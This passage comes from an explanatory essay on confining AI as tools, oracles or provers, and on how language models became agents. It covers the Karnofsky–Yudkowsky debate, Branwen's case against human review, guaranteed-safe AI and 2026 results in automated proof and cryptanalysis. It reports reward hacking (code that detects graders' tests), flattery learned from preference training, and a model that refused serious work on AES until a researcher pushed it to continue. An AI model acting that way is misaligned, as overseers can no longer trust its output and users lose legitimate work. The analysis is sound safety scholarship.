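The machine's criterion for choosing what to tell the user also matters. If it picks the description that will leave the user with the most accurate beliefs, it may choose a gloomy forecast that comes true because the user hears it, as with the bank run. If it picks the description that will lead to the best outcome, it may choose a false one.

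Karnofsky's proposal could avoid both incentives because he wanted a fixed procedure for displaying plans, not one shaped by a score. Nothing would push such a procedure to hide the loss of the music, though it might still fail to mention it. The grandmother's family could ask about the music, but only if they thought of it. That risk is milder than deception, but it grows as plans become longer and less familiar. *Tools versus agents*, a post on the same distinction, judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent. It assumed that a tool would be driven to trick its users unless carefully programmed not to, which Karnofsky disputed.

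### What the two sides granted

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he and Karnofsky discussed how the idea would apply to AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined mathematically. Karnofsky suggested writing a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it, answer questions about the plan's effects and then stop. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, so nobody can direct it at a goal in the outside world, and that people couldn't read its internal models.

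Karnofsky said he had chosen AIXI for its precision, not because it was promising. He accepted that these problems were serious and that general AI might require a very different approach from ordinary software. But he thought that developers usually find ways to make complicated programs understandable, and that building tools and testing them was faster and safer than trying to prove an agent safe in advance. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a program that blended 107 algorithms and had won a contest to predict film ratings for Netflix. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, but neither man produced any evidence about this.

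Yudkowsky said that tools were not obviously the best choice, and that building one safely would take the same specialists as building a safe agent. He did not say that tools were impossible or the wrong choice. He wanted programmers to be able to understand parts of his own AI, and thought that making this possible might account for 30% of the trouble.

In the end, Karnofsky changed his position more. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Together with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, it also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers.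 In 2012 he had thought both of these things possible but unlikely. He still thought tools might work, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. In 2023 people were still arguing, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, about how much language models behaved like agents.

### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Karnofsky had changed his mind about what engineers could build, but Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, was more interested in what people would choose to use. His 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that tools would lose out to agents because they would be both worse at getting things done and less intelligent.

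The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow come to dominate. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes of work, plus 10 minutes for a person to review the result. If a machine does the work k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

100 / (90/k + 10).

However large k becomes, this never reaches 10.

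| Speed-up of the work (k) | Work, in minutes | Work and review, in minutes | Overall speed-up | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 9.9 | 112 |

Dropping the review gains little at first, but once the machine works 100 times faster than the person it replaced, a competitor who drops it finishes 12 times sooner. Tallinn had predicted in 2011 that rival groups would try to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for people. Yudkowsky noted that a lot of software already acts without waiting for human approval, such as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix.

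Branwen's clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that waited for human approval could not stay in business. But doing without reviewers can also be expensive. In 2012 faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Branwen was not surprised, because firms that can't have many people in the loop will find it hard to work out what has gone wrong and step in.

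Amdahl's law applies to every slow step, not only to human review. If a drug company needs a month to test each molecule its software suggests, cutting a ten-minute review saves about 0.02% of the time. Companies can also hire more reviewers. Ten people can check ten times as many insurance claims as one, although each claim still takes at least ten minutes. That delay rules out this solution for traders, but an insurer can accept it and will mainly be concerned about the wages.

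An insurer would therefore compare the cost of reviews with the cost of mistakes. If a review costs $10 and catches a serious error in one claim out of 200, it pays for itself when the average error costs more than $2,000. If the machine improves to one such error in 20,000 claims, the break-even point rises to $200,000. Better machines therefore weaken the case for human review, as Branwen expected, but review may still be worthwhile where a single mistake can cost millions. A company will also tend to count only its own losses, so when mistakes harm other people, it may drop the review too soon unless the law prevents it.

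### When the reviewer makes things worse

The argument so far depends on human review improving the result. Branwen doubted that this would last, citing "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and people, not always grandmasters, added a lot by choosing among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

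Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the computer can see the whole board. A doctor reviewing a treatment plan may know something about the patient that the computer doesn't. Branwen also says that human error causes most airline accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer on balance. Accident figures can't show whether they do, because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

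He is more convincing about the loss of skill. Drivers who always follow a satnav get worse at noticing when it is wrong, and the more people trust a tool, the less carefully they check it. Someone who approves everything makes the job ten minutes longer without making it safer. Tool AI could therefore survive commercially and still fail as a safety measure, because the person responsible for the decision is no longer making it.

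Branwen also questioned whether Google Maps was really a tool. Google wants user traffic and advertising revenue, and he assumed that it constantly runs experiments on users to get more of both. Drivers follow the routes the program displays, which changes road traffic, and the program receives data about the result. He called the program a "secret agent" with a hidden goal.

YouTube is a better-documented example. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher said this was YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still decided what to watch, so the new system left the final action to people, as Karnofsky's tools do, but its training rewarded it for changing what they did. Karnofsky's test would not detect this difference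 because it depends only on who carries out the plan.

### Would an agent also think better?

Branwen's other argument would matter even in a world with no competition, because it says that confinement makes a machine less intelligent. He begins with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always choose to do nothing but compute and answer. If T is the set of things a tool can do and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

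best result from A ≥ best result from T.

This is true, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is. Giving a calculator a robot arm satisfies the inequality without making it any better at arithmetic. Branwen acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still believe tools and agents are equally intelligent.

He also explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses while learning. Suppose a machine earns one point for each question it answers. It can also try ten outside actions, all of them useless. It loses five points per attempt and needs four attempts to learn that an action is useless, so it loses 200 points in total. Over 10,000 questions, this agent finishes 2% behind a tool that only answers. Over 100 questions, the tool earns 100 points and the agent ends up with minus 100.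 If one of the actions did permanent damage, the agent might never recover.

The essay's argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the agent's score measures what its owner wants. A sales program that earns points for bookings might make 50 a week while a person approves every message. Once it can send messages itself, it might make 60 by promising refunds that the company doesn't offer. The program could refrain from making those promises, but its score gives it no reason to. The extra freedom therefore improves its score, as the proof implies, but leaves the company worse off.

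In the more substantial part of the argument, Branwen lists many ways that machine-learning systems improve by making choices. He calls all of these choices actions, but a confined system could make most of them.

| What the system chooses | Example | Could a confined system do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of its input to concentrate on | A translation program looking back at an important word | Yes |
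| How long to compute | Stopping early on an easy picture | Yes, up to a limit |
| What to store and look up | A memory built for the problem in hand | Yes |
| Which existing examples to learn from | Equal numbers of cats and dogs | Yes |
| How to design and train a network | The number of layers, the size of each adjustment | Yes, on a walled-off computer |
| Which new examples to ask for | A picture that a person should label | Yes, if people reply |
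| What to find on the internet | The most informative photographs | Only with a connection, and its searches would send information out |
| What to practise in a simulation | Games of Go against itself | Yes, if somebody can write the simulation |
| What to try in the physical world | Different ways of gripping a cup | No, unless people do it on its behalf |

Branwen is right that good thinking involves constant choices, as Turing had said about proofs. Modern language models, including those that only produce text, work mainly by choosing where to concentrate, which engineers call attention. Such choices can be harmful, and a system that redesigns itself could become hard for its makers to understand. But the choices don't require any power over the outside world, so Karnofsky's tool could make them too. They therefore do little to show that the tool would be less intelligent.

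### Practice in a game and practice in the world

Branwen's most impressive example is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to about professional level. It then played against itself, explored positions that appeared in none of those games, and became better than any human. Learning by doing clearly helped a great deal, but AlphaGo did it all in a simulation, where the rules were known exactly and a loss used up only computing time. When it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones on the board.

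The example also shows what a system can miss if it learns only from records. Good Go players avoid certain terrible strategies, so a program that has learned only from their games has hardly ever seen these strategies and may respond badly when an opponent tries one. Branwen concludes that a tool may be safe in that it isn't an agent, yet "very unsafe" because it fails as soon as anything unusual happens. This is his best argument about intelligence, and it applies to medicine or engineering as much as to Go, since experts there also avoid the worst mistakes and so leave few records of what follows them.

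Go programs can fill the gap with simulated games, but nobody has a complete simulation of a hospital. Karnofsky had noticed the same limit in 2011, when he told Tallinn that a program could teach itself chess by trial and error because people know the rules, whereas a general intelligence would seem to need a perfect simulation of the real world. He meant this as a reason to doubt that such a machine could teach itself. It also suggests that an agent would have a real advantage in subjects where nobody can write an accurate simulation and the existing records leave out what matters.

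Branwen's example of a robot arm is closer to this. Suppose picking up a cup takes ten movements in the right order, with ten options for each. Random attempts would succeed once in ten billion tries, so a collection of them would probably contain no successes to learn from. A learner that could tell after each movement whether it was getting closer, and kept whatever worked, would need at most about 100 tries. Without this feedback, an agent would do almost as badly as the tool. Branwen accepts this, and calls reinforcement learning a "terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Recordings of people picking up cups would help either kind of machine.

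Even here, a technician could try the movements on the machine's behalf. That is practical for 100 attempts but not for a million, at which point the technician slows the machine's learning much as the reviewer slows its work. Where agents do learn more than tools, the reason is often economic again, because people are slow and expensive. How much this matters depends on how many trials a subject needs and how much people can safely leave to a simulation. Branwen lists a 2019 report by Eric Drexler that reaches the opposite conclusion about the market, that collections of narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency.

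## Restricting a machine to proofs and other narrow reasoning (2019–2026)

Oracles and tools are usually single machines with general intelligence and a limit on what they may do. Developers could instead narrow what each machine works on, or accept its answers only in a form they can check. The Drexler report that Branwen mentioned proposes a system with no single general machine.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that most AI in use came as separate services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, each doing a bounded job with limited resources. He expected companies to keep adding services until the collection could do whatever people wanted from a general AI, with no single agent in charge. The collection would include a service for developing new services, to handle jobs that nobody had foreseen. AI research is also a set of tasks, so machines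 could take it over one task at a time. AI would then speed up its own progress through increasingly automated research, without any program needing to rewrite itself.

Drexler's main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. If training rewarded good translations and penalised wasted computing, the system would use its knowledge only for translating, so broad knowledge need not bring broad goals. Drexler also separated learning from performing. For example, a company can pool the experience of thousands of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally, test it and release it, so the software in each car doesn't have to change itself on the road.

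Drexler applied the same thinking to advice. Suppose a medical adviser recommends a treatment that cures 80% of the patients who take it, and nobody recovers without it. If the adviser describes the treatment honestly, half the patients accept, and 40% of all patients recover. If it exaggerates the benefits, 90% accept and 72% recover. Training that rewards recoveries among all patients will therefore favour exaggeration. Training that rewards the recovery rate only among patients who accept gives the adviser a score of 80% either way, so persuading more patients doesn't raise its score. Drexler acknowledged that competition might still favour advisers whose messages people found appealing.

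### Would the services stay separate?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a single agent.

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks could be divided up. As he wrote his reply, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that came from conversations and reading and kept changing. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Systems that learned a whole task at once were already outperforming systems that people had designed in parts. If many services needed the same abilities, merging them would also be more efficient.

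Something would also have to decide which services to use. For a long project, this overseer would need to plan, understand a wide range of subjects and follow the work for months, so it would look much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo imagined a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company would have no reason to keep that person, and might leave the system to pursue a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

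Drexler argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible if the main concern is time, because a company that spends a month planning a factory loses little if a director takes another day to read the plan. It is less convincing if the director's changes usually make the plan worse, as human changes eventually did in advanced chess.

Language models have since supported Ngo on one point and Drexler on another. A single model now translates, summarises and writes programs, so the abilities did merge. But these models acquired most of their knowledge from text, whereas Ngo had reported that many researchers expected superhuman AI to come from agents trained in simulated worlds. The translation example still holds up well, because a general model can do a bounded job. However, the limits come from the job, and the same model can do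 something quite different for its next user.

### A scientist that knows nothing about people

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", a proposal to limit a machine's knowledge by training it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

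The main purpose was to keep the system from modelling people, because a machine with no detailed idea of how people think would be much less able to trick them. Hubinger also suggested that a system that models agents, such as humans, is more likely to become an agent itself. Chalmers had proposed a similar precaution for his simulated world, but Hubinger's version would let the machine learn real physics and chemistry.

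Hubinger did not think restricting the subject matter would be enough. He expected that the best possible STEM AI, with unlimited training, would still develop instrumental goals that put it at odds with people. A system restricted to permitted subjects could also build another model that reasoned about forbidden ones. If asked to design a better learning algorithm, for instance, it might produce one that learns about its users. Developers would therefore have to check what the system built as well as what it reasoned about.

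Such a machine could still predict how proteins fold or develop new materials, which might bring larger economic benefits than any other use of advanced AI. But it could not help make other AI systems safe for people, because that work requires thinking about people. Hubinger feared that STEM AI might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control. He thought developers might reduce this problem by using the system to develop technologies that could help with safety, such as copying a human brain into a computer, but he was unsure that this would work.

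The proposal also requires separating facts about people from other technical knowledge, which is hard in practice. Medicine and engineering contain many of these facts, including the doses that patients tolerate and the mistakes that pilots make. Without any of them, a machine could design a cockpit but could not judge whether a person could fly from it.

### Answers that carry their own proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro, who had warned about the chess-playing robot, proposed restricting the form of an AI's answers. The AI could think about anything, but people would run its programs only if each came with a mathematical proof that it met their requirements. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code.

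The idea relies on the fact that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard, but checking it only requires going through the steps. A checker for MetaMath, a system for writing formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

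Breaking a proof into parts can make it much easier to find. A two-symbol alphabet allows about a trillion strings of 40 symbols. If a machine can split a 40-symbol proof into two independent proofs of 20 symbols each, it has only about two million strings to try.

People therefore would not need to trust the AI, or even understand its proof. A deceptive system could submit a false proof, but a correct checker would reject it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but never the checker. They also wanted to build the rule into hardware, so that powerful computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof, and machines that make DNA would fill only orders that had been proved safe.

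They called this the only path to controllable AI. Part of their argument is that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it will avoid some bad outcome, there must be a way to bring that outcome about. That is correct in principle, because anyone with unlimited time could check every state. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to check one by one. A machine could therefore be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down.

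People must also choose the right property to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would not have made the missiles any safer.

### The pump and the patient

Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 others, including Yoshua Bengio, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that, if the world model is right, the AI or a particular output meets the specification.

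Suppose an AI has written the program for a hospital drug pump. A nurse enters the patient's weight in kilograms and a requested dose in milligrams. Engineers could apply the scheme as follows.

1. The world model says only that the weight and the dose are positive numbers.
2. The specification says that the pump must never deliver more than 2 milligrams for each kilogram entered.
3. The verifier examines the program, which delivers either the requested dose or twice the entered weight, whichever is smaller. The smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them, so the program meets the specification for every possible input.

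This one-line proof covers infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do. But if the specification says that the pump must never harm a patient, the world model has to include how the drug acts on the body, what else the patient is taking, how well their kidneys work, and the nurse who enters their weight. If she enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, as 154, the pump will allow 308 milligrams instead of 140. The original proof would still be correct, but the patient could receive more than twice the safe limit.

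Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of a similar contrast. An AI that translates a program from one programming language to another has to produce a program that does the same thing, which engineers can often define precisely. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is much harder to define, because the same advice may help one person and hurt another. Developers could instead require it never to give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

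The scheme doesn't require anyone to predict exactly what people will do. The world model can list everything a nurse might type, and the verifier must then show that the pump is safe in every case. The verifier would fail here because some entries lead to an overdose. That failure is useful because it might persuade the hospital to install beds that weigh the patient, but a chatbot's designers have no remedy that simple.

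Nor does the scheme always demand a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to 10, which gives one with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests come near the bottom. A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure comes near the top. They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will in fact be safe with a probability of at least

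(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in 1,000 and each step lasts an hour. The guaranteed probability of safety is 97.6% over a day, but only about 37% over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This is one reason to approve a system for short periods and verify it again before each renewal. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that detect when events depart from the model, and a simpler backup system that can take over, because just switching a system off can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car's controller on a motorway.

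Some critics think the world is too complicated for this approach. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" general AI was feasible because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI will operate. Physics is probably not the main obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can work out from physical laws alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the details of human cells.

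They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This is less persuasive, because a planner needs to be right only about the course of action it has chosen, while a safety guarantee has to cover every possible one.

The scheme's best feature is that it forces developers to write down their assumptions. A regulator who reads the assumption that the nurse will always enter weights in kilograms can object before anyone is hurt. This may prevent most problems with a narrow device, but the list of assumptions for a general assistant would be enormous, and nobody has yet written a convincing one.

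### What machines proved in 2026

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested starting with an AI that could interact only with a program that checks proofs. It would read mathematics and computer science, and would be allowed only to add proved statements to a library. It could then help verify more ambitious systems. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a program that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a MetaMath collection, but people had already proved those theorems.

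By 2026 machines were solving problems that people had failed to solve. The Brief (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues that comes close to the restricted prover. A language model suggests strategies, and Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, accepts or rejects the result. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Each problem cost hundreds of dollars.

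Other models settled better-known problems. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), OpenAI researchers used a GPT model to resolve the unit distance conjecture, a particularly hard Erdős problem about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a calculation built from polynomials can be reversed.

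Theoretical computer science changed too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof written in Lean of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It also lists candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

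When Lean accepts a proof, people can trust the result without trusting the model, as Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. But they can't tell from the proof how the machine found it, which matters because a model that thinks by itself in text is much easier to confine than a large team of agents with computers and a library.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was at the large end of this range. Quanta Magazine reported in September that 10,000 autonomous agents had found a case in which the equations "blow up", meaning that a quantity becomes infinite. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the agents worked for about 88 hours and produced 2.7 million messages and around 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Their combined hours amount to about a century of work for a single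 agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The agents also depended on people to choose the problem and on earlier human work in the subject. OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the most famous open problems. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the agents used. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had learned of progress he and a colleague had made on a related problem and had adopted their method. OpenAI denied this.

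A checker can establish that a proof is valid, but as with the pump, people still have to decide whether it proves what they wanted to know. In this case, Lean confirmed a proof about a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The Next Web noted that mathematicians have to decide whether that version answers the official prize question.

Smaller efforts have also used teams of agents. Scientific American reported that, for another of OpenAI's proofs, the model was prompted to divide its work among as many as 64 agents. Using several agents saves time, and agents that check one another's work can catch false proofs and invented references.

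### A broken signature scheme

Mathematical work can have practical consequences, even though a theorem changes nothing by itself. Turing listed both mathematics and cryptography among the fields that need little contact with the outside world, but people rely on cryptography to protect their bank accounts and private messages. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. These signatures let a computer confirm, for example, that a website is genuine.

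Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Leiden staff helped design HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most such schemes now in use. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices being hard to solve. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a grid, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Several Mythos agents worked on this in an isolated computing environment. They read published research, ran calculations in the programming language Python and the mathematics program Sage, and exchanged messages. One agent dismissed the key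 idea as impractical. Another found a way to make it work, and after more messages the two agreed.

The process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person overseeing it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. To show that the attack worked, the agents then wrote a program that carried it out from start to finish.

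For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the original security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the team withdrew HAWK from consideration.

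Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, and the review exists to find such flaws. The consequences would have been much more serious if the model had broken a scheme already in use and the operator had kept the method secret. The agents would not have needed any more access to the world, because one person could have used the attack program. Restricting a machine to mathematics therefore limits what it can do directly, but people can still use its answers to cause harm.

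Such attacks may also become cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that trend lasted another five years, a $100,000 attack would cost about $100. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models had each broken six to 12 full-strength schemes in a new collection of code-breaking tasks, so HAWK was not an isolated success.

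### When checking is the slow part

Anthropic's other main result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to judge how secure the full one is. Mythos Preview found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to run, which made it harder to confirm. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

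| Result | How the system worked | Time and cost | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős and number-sequence problems | A language model with a proof checker | Hundreds of dollars per problem | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents | 88 hours, millions of dollars | Lean |
| HAWK | Several agents with software and published papers | 60 hours, about $100,000 | They ran the attack |
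| Seven-round AES | Agents that proposed ideas and tested them by experiment | About a week, about $100,000 | Two researchers, for nearly a month |

The AES result is an example of the bottleneck that Branwen described, though without the human check Anthropic would have had a method that might not work. Proof checkers and working attack programs remove most of the delay caused by human checking. Few other subjects have a similar test, and there is none for whether a contract is fair or a pension reform is sound.

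This makes it risky to generalise from the results of 2026. They show that machines can reason at great depth, including about questions that defeated experts for decades, without a body or physical experiments. But the successes came on problems where a computer could check answers for the system or its users. A machine that could solve only such problems would be an extraordinary mathematician and would still be unable to run a school or advise on a divorce.

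The results are also weak evidence for STEM AI, because Mythos Preview, the model that attacked HAWK, was not one. It took instructions in English, and Anthropic had already shown that it could find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. At first it refused to work seriously on AES, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher sent messages telling it to aim for discoveries worth publishing, and it kept going. Nobody knows whether a model that had never read anything about people could reach the same level, or how much worse it would be at mathematics without that material.

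The model's design also did nothing to keep it on its subject. The walled-off computer limited what it could affect, and its instructions set its task, but it could still think about anything its training had covered. During the AES work, Claude proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher had to tell it to stay with the original target. The change would have been harmless, and one message was enough to prevent it. To keep a less cooperative system to mathematics, developers would need the inspection tools that Hubinger assumed. Those tools would have to detect forbidden thoughts in a machine whose makers, who were not cryptographers, needed weeks to check a single result.

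## How text predictors were turned into agents, and what they gained (2020–2026)

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that attacked HAWK, began, like other leading language models, as a text predictor. A model at that stage only assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training adjusts the network to make the token the author wrote more likely. The score is log loss, as it was for the oracle that forecast bank failures. That oracle could improve its score by frightening depositors, but a text predictor can't influence its training text, which already exists.

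Predicting text well takes many different abilities. If a receipt lists three coffees at $4 each, a reader who can multiply can predict the total. A model can learn multiplication, French grammar and the rules of chess without separate lessons, because the text contains examples of all of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was strong evidence of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al.) reported that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. It nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right. A search of its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems found only 17, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

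GPT-3 surprised both sides of the tool-and-agent debate. Those who favoured tools had mostly pictured separate programs for separate jobs, while those who expected agents had mostly thought that such broad ability would come only with goals. GPT-3 was a single program that could attempt almost any written task without pursuing goals of its own. In 2023, some people who had followed the debate thought both sides had been fairly wrong. Others thought it was too early to judge because they still expected developers to turn these systems into agents within a few years, as developers went on to do.

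### Imitating people who want things

People usually write for a reason, such as to argue, sell something, apologise or make plans, so a model that predicts their words has to predict the behaviour of agents. In an online discussion under the essay *AGI isn't just a technology*, one commenter said that language models showed a surprising lack of agency, since they respond to a prompt and then stop. Another replied that they showed an enormous amount, because training on human text is a kind of behavioural cloning, or learning to copy an agent's recorded choices. The second commenter added that models write plans without being asked, and that within weeks of GPT-3's appearance someone had connected it to a computer's command line.

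The two commenters were talking about different things. A model that stops when its answer ends has shown no drive of its own, but it can still write what someone with a drive would say, and another program can turn that text into actions.

In the essay "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus built a theory on this distinction. Janus compared a text predictor to the laws of physics and the characters it writes to things that happen under those laws. On this view, a model can write a scheming courtier's lines without scheming itself.

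Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued for a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Their best example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person chooses the object at the start. If a model plays that part and the user asks it to reveal the object, it will name something that fits its earlier answers. If the user goes back one step and asks again, it may name a different object that fits them equally well. No single object had been fixed, and Shanahan and colleagues suggested that the model's character is often not fixed either, but is narrowed a little further by each new sentence.

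This theory gives some reason to doubt that a predictor has lasting wishes of its own, but it is much less reassuring about what a predictor can do. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that people who send real money to a fraudulent character lose it even if the model was only playing a part. The theory also fits a pure predictor better than it fits the models companies now sell. A predictor that continues a beginner's chess game should play badly, because a beginner would. But developers who reward a model for winning push it to play well, whatever character it started with.

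### Training for results

Developers first moved away from pure prediction by training models on human preferences. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The team trained a second network to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to make the model produce answers that this network scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion adjustable connections to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, although it almost certainly knew less.

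Preference training rewards a model for its effect on a reader. The model usually earns that reward by being helpful, but it can also earn it by flattering the reader, for the same reason that Drexler's medical adviser could gain by exaggerating.

In 2025 reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became the more important method. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this clearly that January with a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a text predictor, gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. The training included no examples of how people reason. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to write much longer answers and to go back over its own steps.

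R1-Zero still only wrote text, but its training now reinforced any line of reasoning that led to the right answer, whether or not a person would have written it. Confining a model to text therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to pursue results. If the grader runs only a few tests on a program, training will also reinforce code that recognises those tests and prints the expected output.

It is less clear how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original predictors on a single attempt, but the originals solved more problems when given hundreds. A predictor that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994). If training raises the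 2% to 70%, the model becomes far more useful, even though the problem was already within its reach. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia later trained a model for longer, and it solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, but much of its early benefit came from making the model more reliable.

### Tools and a loop

A language model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues showed with Toolformer that a model could learn this from prediction alone, without any reward for completing tasks. They had a model insert requests to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, kept the requests whose results made the following words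 easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those requests included.

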